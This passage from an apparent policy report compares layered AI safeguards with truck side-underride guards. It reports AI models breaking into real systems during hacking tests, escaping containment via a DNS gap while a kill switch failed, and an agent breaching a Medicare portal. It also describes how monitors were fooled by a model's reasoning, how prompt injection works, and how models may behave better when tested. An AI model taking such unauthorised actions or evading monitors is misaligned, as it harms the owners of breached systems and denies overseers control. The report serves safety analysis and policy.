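The open connection made the break-ins possible. Little else prevented them because the belief that the test was sealed had weakened the other safeguards before the exercise began.

Anthropic had switched off its filters against hacking because they would have blocked the exercise and because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It acknowledges in its July report that this is safe only if the environment is properly contained. Nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened, and neither company had reviewed the logs closely enough to notice the connection. Anthropic observed that a test with only fictional targets can seem low-risk. The false statement in the instructions also gave the models a ready explanation for anything that looked real.

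Anthropic later ran several monitors on the records of the first three incidents to see whether monitoring would have helped. The table shows how much of each model's activity the monitors flagged.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against hacking | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Monitor that checks each action in a coding product | 66% | 55% | 7% |
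| Monitor that reads the records afterwards | About 1% | About 50% | Flagged, but only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

The hacking filters would have stopped all three models, but they would also have stopped a properly sealed exercise. The monitor from the coding product may have missed most of the internal model's actions because it was instructed not to block capture-the-flag exercises. It had a similar problem to the models, since an attack on a real company looks acceptable if it is mistaken for part of the exercise.

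The monitor that reads records afterwards had evidently accepted Mythos 5's claim that nothing was real. In its next test, Anthropic removed Mythos 5's written reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, and the share of actions that the monitor flagged rose from about 1 to about 50 percent. The monitor was itself a Claude model and might have shared Mythos 5's blind spots, but this result points to its reliance on Mythos 5's reasoning instead. Two safeguards can therefore fail together because one relies on the other's account of events, even if they would have judged the raw evidence differently.

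Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not have helped in every case. The monitor caught the internal model only because of what the model wrote about the harm it had done, and flagged nothing in the model's actions and results alone. Two monitors, one with access to the reasoning and one without, would together have caught all three cases. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they show how two imperfect monitors with different information can each catch what the other misses.

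The models' training is harder to assess. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. It suggested that models may lean towards thinking they are in a simulation because many of their training exercises are simulations, where that conclusion is correct. If so, the bias is an example of the last condition on Dung and Mai's list, that something learned in training becomes dangerous elsewhere. Tests before release did not reveal the problem because Anthropic had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

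Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is plausible for these four, but isolation only contains bad behaviour, and some tests and most useful work require internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had deliberately given the model internet access.

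### Prompt injection since 2022

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model will read, such as a web page or an email. A model asked to summarise the email may carry out the hidden instructions instead. The programmer Simon Willison named the problem in September 2022. It has become more serious as companies have let models access private files, send messages or make purchases.

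The weakness arises because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is supposed to process as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. A filter or monitor that is also a language model has the same weakness if it reads the same material. Ghanem lists prompt injection among the flaws that can affect every model in a software team when the models share tools and sources of text.

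In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never have a remedy as complete as the one for SQL injection, an older attack in which a database treats text from a user as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but language models make no such separation internally. The centre advised organisations to limit the damage that a successful prompt injection could do, and not to use language models where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

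Developers have said much the same. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams on the web, was unlikely ever to be fully "solved". A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about 1 percent of the time when the model was operating a web browser. Anthropic called this a meaningful risk and said that no such system was immune. Both companies had an interest in presenting the weakness as unavoidable because they were selling products that had it, but the British agency had no such interest.

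A low attack success rate in a developer's test may also not last. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, reported on attempts to hijack an AI agent in a simulated workplace. The best existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time, and a new one that the institute's testers developed for the agent's model succeeded 81 percent.

A partial remedy is to restrict what the model can do after reading untrusted text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system in which ordinary software controls where information may go, whatever the model has read. The system completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard test while guaranteeing protection against certain attacks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected system. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced an optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which restricts some of the tools that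 an attacker could use to extract data. As with a restricted environment, these measures do not require the model to recognise the attack, but they make the product less useful.

Prompt injection is therefore a known gap with no complete remedy, unlike side underride at speeds up to 40 mph. But a company can still decide how much access to give a model that reads untrusted text.

### Limits of the comparison with trucks

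People who attack AI systems look for weak points, whereas side underride crashes are accidents. An average failure rate is less informative when an attacker can choose the inputs. If two filters fail together on one request in a thousand, ordinary users will rarely trigger the failure, but an attacker who finds such a request can reuse and share it. Publishing details of a gap can also make it more dangerous, which was never a concern with side underride.

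This is a good reason not to apply the arithmetic of crashes directly to deliberate attacks. But it makes shared weaknesses more important, because an attacker needs only one way past all the safeguards. It also does not apply to every AI failure. In the test incidents, the models were carrying out the exercise they had been given, and no outsider was trying to defeat Anthropic's safeguards.

AI models also change much faster than trailers, which stay in use for about 15 years. A developer can replace a model or update a filter for all its customers within months, unless it has released the model for anyone to download. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 exercise in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 33 percent. The newer model did so only in runs where it wrote that the environment was fake, which was true, so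 the figures may not apply to real systems.

But replacing models frequently can also make a problem worse. In the same simulation, the older Opus 4.7 took a severely harmful action in only 22 percent of runs. A safeguard that worked with one model has to be tested again with the next, unlike a side guard, which will perform much the same a year after it passes a crash test. Prompt injection has persisted through every generation of models since 2022 because the way they process text has not changed.

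## How AI developers decide whether to close a gap

An AI developer can change its own safeguards without waiting for a regulator. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after a model in a training environment that should have been offline sent a question to an outside chatbot. It resumed on 1 October after adding new blocks. A developer can also leave a gap open. Its own rules usually determine which test results require a decision, while the cost of a repair and the behaviour of competitors influence what it decides.

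### From a test result to a decision

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which link test results to the safeguards a model needs. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without additional safeguards. Testers then check whether a model is approaching one of those levels. If it is, the developer has to add safeguards, limit who can use the model, or withhold it.

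OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of capability at which a model needs safeguards. A model rated High needs them before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work. It then advises the company's leaders, who decide.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might merit a Critical rating for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then began monitoring Astra whenever it used tools, not only during training and tests. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating. With the right access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had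 launched Astra with stronger safeguards by 11 September, when Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) described heavy demand for it.

A developer can also release a model but limit who can use some of its capabilities. OpenAI offers some hacking and biology capabilities only to experts it has vetted, according to 日本時事新聞 (2026), a Japanese news site.

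Developers' safety frameworks specify more precisely when a developer must act than how good its safeguards must be. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the safeguard sections of the 2025 version for mostly setting no level of assurance. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a firmer rule, under which a model that had passed a danger threshold normally needed a specified set of safeguards before release. The current version (2026) calls instead for a "strong argument" that the risk is low, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes an argument strong.

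### Whether the frameworks cover joint failure

All three frameworks address the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, so they don't simply score each safeguard alone. However, none appears to require evidence that the safeguards fail independently.

| Developer | What the framework requires | How it treats joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A strong argument, usually based on several measures together | Judges the overall risk, with no test of independence |
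| OpenAI | A report on capabilities and a report on safeguards | Adopts defence in depth, with no measure of overlap |
| Google DeepMind | A safety case that reviewers accept before release and before large internal rollouts | Leaves it to the safety case |

A reviewer at any of these companies could therefore ask whether two safeguards share a weakness, but no rule requires it. Outsiders have little opportunity to ask. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found that Google's framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

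Anthropic's policy comes closest to identifying a common cause of safeguard failures in its guidance on AI that can automate research. Once AI can do this, AI systems might produce much of the evidence about their own safety, so Anthropic says developers should consider whether those systems have manipulated it. Otherwise, one deceptive model could corrupt the evidence for several safeguards at once. But this guidance is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone.

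Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to detect is "very unlikely" in its models. Four narrower claims support this, none of them stronger than "unlikely". Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. If each argument alone would cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of three, four independent arguments would cut them by a factor of 81, but four versions of the same argument would still cut them only by a factor of three. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could undermine more than one of the four claims, and Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

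The report also rates it only "somewhat likely" that other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model did have hidden misalignment of this kind. This is the right kind of estimate for layered defence, because it concerns how the remaining safeguards perform after one has failed.

OpenAI applies the idea most clearly to its networks. Since August it has designed them so that breaking into one program or service is not enough to reach the internet. It also tests how easy each model is to monitor, during training and before release. This matters because its monitors read the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what the model is doing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company designs its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). If training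 did teach a model to hide them, the training and the monitoring would fail together.

### What a safety case could demand

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability can bring behaviour nobody predicted.

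Nuclear regulators already require a step that AI frameworks lack. Under a policy the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1993, a company that wants software to run a reactor's protection system must analyse what would happen if a shared fault disabled it. If the reactor would lose a safety function, the company must provide a different means of protection and document its reasons for thinking the same fault would not disable both.

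An AI developer could start by listing what each safeguard relies on, such as the model's written reasoning or the absence of an internet connection. Anything that several safeguards rely on is a possible common cause of failure. The developer would then assume that it had failed and show what would still prevent harm. In Anthropic's hacking tests, the filters were off and nobody was watching, so this exercise would have shown that preventing harm depended almost entirely on the environment being sealed.

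The next step is to measure how often both safeguards miss the same request. Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in 100, and so does a monitor when tested separately. Multiplying the two rates gives one in 10,000, which is correct only if the failures are independent. To check, the developer can run the monitor on requests that the filter missed. If the monitor misses 30 percent of those, the two together miss three in 1,000, which is thirty times the rate calculated by multiplying. If the monitor catches all of 300 such requests, the developer can be about 95 percent confident that it misses no more than 1 percent of requests that get past the filter, which would support the figure of one in 10,000.

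Finding 300 misses by random sampling would take about 30,000 harmful requests, so developers would probably hire people or train models to look for misses instead. The requests they find might not be typical of real misuse.

Developers can also test every layer at once. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on an exercise in which testers make a model try to steal data despite all the safeguards around it. A weakness the safeguards share affects the result even if nobody suspected it. But passing such a test is reassuring only if the testers are at least as good at attacking the system as a real misaligned model would be.

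*Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, treats safety case methodology as an open research question. A safety case could also become a formality if nobody outside the company is allowed to challenge it. NHTSA's cost-benefit analysis was also a structured argument, yet it contained mismatched trailer numbers.

### What a repair costs

Filters use computing power and block some harmless requests. The best public figures are for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, filters trained on examples generated from written rules about what a model may discuss. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent in a test with 10,000 machine-written attempts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes its replacement.

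| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Ordinary requests refused because of the filters | 0.38% | 0.05% |

Lowering the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% would reduce refusals from 38,000 to 5,000 a day for a service with ten million daily requests. Nearly all of these refusals would be mistakes, since very few people ask about chemical or biological weapons.

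The first version also had a joint failure, because one filter checked the request and another checked the answer. Attackers could split a harmful question into innocent-looking pieces or have the model answer in code words, and neither filter had enough context to detect the harm. Anthropic responded with a filter that checks both sides of the conversation together. On its own, this filter needed about 50 percent more computation than the old pair, so Anthropic put a check that needs much less computation in front of it. That first check examines the model's internal activity and passes on only suspicious conversations.

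OpenAI's new monitoring system also starts with a cheap check and sends only suspicious cases to more expensive ones. This saves money partly by giving up redundancy, because the later stages never check the cases that the first one passes. If each of two stages misses one harmful case in ten, independently of the other, together they miss 19 percent. If both checked every case and either could raise the alarm, they would miss only 1 percent, but they would cost more and raise more false alarms. Developers can reduce the number of missed cases by setting the first stage to flag cases on weaker suspicion.

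OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. It has promised not to bill customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A side guard costs about 7 percent of the price of a new trailer, based on NHTSA's figures. The two percentages have different bases, since OpenAI monitors only part of its computing, but they suggest that relative cost alone does not explain why a company adopts one safeguard and rejects another.

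Delay may be a bigger burden than computation. OpenAI wrote in August that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that much of its work on Astra was still paused. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold. After the September incident, the company abandoned the training run of the model involved and planned to start again.

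Safeguards can also put off customers. Many businesses want AI companies to delete their data immediately, but a developer that keeps no records has trouble spotting misuse, such as a criminal using a stolen company account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a compromise the company worked out with more than 100 customers, in which the records needed to detect misuse will stay on servers the customer controls. Anthropic announced the plan on 1 September, to be introduced in phases from later that autumn. In the meantime, eligible customers could use two of its most capable models with no data retained. Anthropic accepted weaker detection for a few months, presumably because it did not want to lose these customers.

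### OpenAI's repairs from July to November 2026

OpenAI began treating the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident on 5 July. It soon stopped frontier models from running code or using internet-capable tools on its research computers, then allowed this again in stages under tighter controls. On 18 August it announced stronger isolation, wider monitoring and a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release.

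Under the August rules, monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they must pause the activity. During the escape on 20 September, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026). The run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The monitoring had met its target, but the August repairs had not ensured that staff could stop a model quickly.

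The model had got out through a gap in the controls on DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. During the pause, OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI was training frontier models without live internet access and using teams of its strongest models to test the containment continually.

The company also built a central halt system. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system goes down. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. Relying on those programs could have disabled the shutdown in many experiments at once. But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop the model, so a run could still continue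 for hours if people hesitate.

Anthropic investigated its own test incidents and found that the successor to Mythos 5 was less prone to such behaviour but still showed it. On 6 October the company also finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months ahead of its target, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. That system addresses misuse by outsiders, not the faulty test environments.

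In August, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November, it announced its own pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Holding back a release gives Anthropic more time to find problems before the public can use a model, but it does not by itself prevent accidents during tests, like those earlier in the year.

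### Why one company can move faster

OpenAI's September pause lasted eleven days, and less than two months after the escape the company had described both the new containment and the halt system. Federal officials first said 57 years ago that they meant to require side protection on trailers. The two intervals are not directly comparable, because OpenAI was repairing its own equipment, while NHTSA would have to impose a rule on a whole industry.

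It is fairer to compare OpenAI with a single trailer maker. The AngelWing side guard passed its 40 mph test only fifteen months after the meeting that led to it. Engineering has taken weeks or months in both industries. The decades of delay in trucking came from deciding whether anyone had to install the guards.

OpenAI could decide quickly because it owned the models, the training environment and the monitors, and paid for the changes itself. It did not have to persuade thousands of buyers or defend a rule in court. It also had more to gain from closing the gap than a trucking company does from fitting a side guard. The July incident compromised OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, and led to a Senate investigation.

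The repairs were fast but incomplete. Eleven weeks after OpenAI began responding to the first escape, another model escaped by a different route. NHTSA's slower process gives outsiders a chance to find flaws before a rule takes effect, whereas an AI company may discover flaws in its repair only when the next model escapes. A company's control over its system also helps much less when nobody knows a complete remedy, as with prompt injection. A company can repair only its own systems, so a rival with the same weakness may leave it unfixed.

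### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its models at an acceptable level whatever other developers did, which could have required it to pause. It dropped that promise in February 2026. The new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic called this a collective action problem and argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

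Trucking companies face a simpler version of this problem, since a company that buys side guards competes with others that don't. But a trucker who fits a guard makes the road a little safer even if nobody else does. Anthropic claims that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. Whether that is true depends on what its competitors would do and how much its own research helps. The company acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen".

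The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, was more favourable in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It thought being honest about constraints was better than making commitments a company would not keep. It also welcomed the new public risk reports, although they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. But it worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

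Both criticisms have force, and events later in 2026 weaken part of Anthropic's argument. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer and still launched Astra by early September. Anthropic halted general releases in November without a binding promise to do so. These cases show that a company acting alone can pause briefly, but they are weaker evidence about a year-long pause, which would give competitors far more time to overtake it. A voluntary pause also gives outsiders less assurance than a commitment they could hold the company to, because the company can end the pause when it chooses.

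Other commitments are also conditional. Anthropic promises to follow some of its industry-wide recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Such terms can support high standards when developers trust each other to meet them, but without that trust, each company can wait for another to go first, as trailer makers and NHTSA did.

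At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with competitors, but Siddiqui reported that agreement might be difficult. TechSpot reported that talk of slowing down together has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* therefore combines joint action by developers with government measures "that shift incentives". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

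### Ratings as a source of pressure

Public crash tests led trailer makers to strengthen their rear guards before any US rule required it. The AI security company Gray Swan similarly runs public contests in which people try to make AI models misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on one in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

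A contest that nearly every model fails may put little pressure on any one developer, as happened with IIHS's side-guard tests. A rating would work better if it published each model's failure rate, so that customers could compare models. Customers have a direct reason to care when an agent leaks data or fakes its results, because those failures harm the company using it. A rating would probably have less effect on failures that mainly harm outsiders, such as the break-ins.

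AI models are harder to rate than trailers because a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested, and developers can train models on tasks like those in a public rating. Changing the scenarios regularly and keeping some secret would help. Gray Swan's independence is also less secure than IIHS's. Insurers fund IIHS and pay less when crashes do less harm, while leading AI developers have sponsored Gray Swan's testing contests. This sponsorship does not show that Gray Swan is biased, but results from several testers with different sources of money would be more convincing.

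A rating of the model alone would not show whether safeguards catch its misbehaviour. An agent that breaks its rules in 4 percent of runs could be less dangerous than one that does so in 1 percent, if monitors reliably stop the first agent's violations but miss the second's. To rate how often the model and its safeguards fail together, a tester would need access to each developer's filters and monitors, and would have to publish how often they miss harmful actions the model takes. Developers have little reason to volunteer for a test they might fail. IIHS did not need trailer makers' permission, because it could buy a trailer and crash a car into it.

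## What laws and courts require of AI developers

Independent testers need a developer's permission to examine its filters and monitors, but a regulator can be given the power to examine them without it. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate advanced AI models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). California has a narrower law in force, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Congress is considering a bill that would override parts of both. All three laws require developers to manage the risks from their models, but none appears to require them to show that their safeguards fail independently.

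### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets extra duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must test such a model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't specify which safeguards they must use or how often those safeguards may fail.

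A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Developers can sign it, as OpenAI has, or demonstrate compliance in another way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer decides what level of risk is acceptable, justifies that choice, and proceeds with a model only if its risk is below that level by a safety margin. The chapter lists filters, refusal training and limited access only as examples of safeguards. The Code comes close to requiring a result, but each developer sets its own standard, whereas the US rule for rear guards sets the same strength test for every trailer maker.

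Several parts of the Code are relevant to safeguards failing together. The safety margin must account for the possibility that someone, or the model itself, will bypass or disable the safeguards. Developers must also test their safeguards against deliberate attack and report the safeguards' limitations to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Code's example of a limitation is one safeguard weakening another, which can happen when training on examples of bad behaviour makes later bad behaviour harder to spot. But a developer could meet these requirements by assessing its safeguards one at a time. They don't require it to measure how often two safeguards miss the same case, or to do the analysis of shared faults that US nuclear regulators require.

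A 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act delayed most duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the delay mainly gave the EU more time.

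Enforcement against model developers began quickly. The European Commission sent its first demands for information about safety and security in August (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In September a spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, how they had changed their safeguards, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

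Questions like these could uncover a shared weakness, even though the Act does not mention shared weaknesses. But someone has to check the answers, and the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the Commission's AI safety unit.

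Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) notes that lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers this year's break-ins. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This exemption might cover a model that escapes from a laboratory test, although developers who sign the Code promise to manage risks during development too. If the exemption applies, the EU can use its strongest powers only after a model is on the market, and several of the 2026 escapes happened before that point.

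### State laws and the federal bill to override them

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but the law does not prescribe particular safeguards or a maximum level of risk. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. This provision comes closest to addressing joint failure, because such a model may defeat several safeguards at once.

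The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
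| EU AI Act, with the Code | Enforceable since August 2026 | Keep risk within a limit that the developer sets and justifies | To the AI Office, in 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework and follow it | To the state emergency office in 15 days; to an authority such as the police in 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | To the state in 72 hours |
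| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill | Publish a framework, follow it and undergo audits | Required for critical safety incidents |

President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that neither the order nor the policy statement is a statute. But a state may weaken its law before a court rules. After the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, the state replaced it in May with a law that dropped many safety and testing requirements. The original act already had many critics, so the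 lawsuits may not have been decisive.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would override state law. Large developers would have to publish a framework and undergo an annual independent audit of whether they follow it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). For the very largest developers, licensed outside organisations would also assess whether the framework reduces catastrophic risk enough, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. The assessment matters more than the audit for joint failure, because a company can follow its framework and still have two safeguards with the same weakness.

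In return, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state could perhaps still require developers to test their safeguards together, but not to publish the results or have an auditor check them. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that the bill does not tie the ban on state rules to the new federal duties, so the ban could survive if a court struck down the duties. AI developers, like trailer makers, would then face no federal requirement and be unlikely to face a state one.

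In November, Trahan proposed a change that would let stricter state laws stand. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves the proposal's chances. But the House has moved slowly so far, and none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### Who had to report the Medicare breach

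In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The EU's Code looks most likely to have required an earlier report. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. But the Code covers only "serious incidents" as the AI Act defines them. The definition does not mention hacking, and it requires that an incident cause death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A breach of an Australian database with minor effects may do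 none of these.

California's law almost certainly did not require a report. It counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if the loss causes death or injury. Other incidents count if they cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that makes harm on that scale more likely. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline was not yet in force, and its law defines these incidents in largely the same way.

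The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would cover more. Its definition includes loss of control over a frontier model even if no one is hurt. If an agent that enters a government portal without permission counts as out of control, the bill would have required OpenAI to report the incident.

Even then, the report would have gone to American officials, and a report under the Code would have gone to Brussels. None of these laws requires a developer whose model enters a system to tell that system's owner. Australia's data breach law requires the organisation that holds the data to give notice, but it cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. A driver who damages a parked car generally has to tell its owner, and a similar rule for AI developers would have addressed the Medicare delay more directly than any of the four laws, although the deadline would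 also have to start when the developer found out.

A developer can report more than the law requires. According to Hennis's *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026), OpenAI told the Commission that its agents had taken over a German wiki, although the takeover did not clearly meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Code encourages such reporting by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Nobody has disclosed when OpenAI filed the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was prompt.

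A report under the Code must contain a root-cause analysis that includes any safeguards that failed or that the model or an attacker got around. If three safeguards had failed, a reader could see this from one file and look for a common reason. US crash records, by contrast, often left out the underride itself. The developer can submit the analysis well after the first report, up to 60 days after resolving the incident.

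Under the Code, a developer may have to review its framework or update its report on a model after a near miss, but it does not have to file a separate incident report. The AI Office may therefore learn late, or not at all, of a case in which four safeguards failed and the fifth held, although such a case would be among the best evidence that the safeguards share a weakness.

### Cost-benefit analysis without a base rate

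The White House order that made NHTSA compare the costs and benefits of side guards does not bind Congress, state legislatures or the EU. The European Commission still published an impact assessment with its first draft of the AI Act in 2021, but that draft had no special duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during negotiations, so the official figures are of little use for estimating costs to frontier developers. Mills's *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (2026) cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs for certain high-risk systems.

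An analyst would have trouble estimating the benefits of a rule for frontier models. NHTSA could at least start from a count of underride deaths, however incomplete. Four years without a certain kind of AI disaster would rule out very little. Even if such disasters struck at random an average of three times every four years, about 5 percent of four-year periods would have none. The models in use today also differ greatly from those of four years ago.

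Break-even analysis doesn't require guessing the probability. The table applies it to a hypothetical rule that costs $100 million a year, using NHTSA's value of $11.9 million per death and ignoring all other losses.

| Deaths in the disaster | Value of preventing it | Cut in yearly probability needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $595 million | 1 in 6 |
| 1,000 | $11.9 billion | 1 in 119 |
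| 1 million | $11.9 trillion | 1 in 119,000 |

Whether the rule is worth its cost depends almost entirely on how seriously the analyst takes the largest disasters. For a disaster that would kill 50 people, the rule is worth its cost only if the risk is high and the rule removes much of it. For one that would kill a million, a tiny reduction in risk is enough, but no experiment could show whether the rule achieves it.

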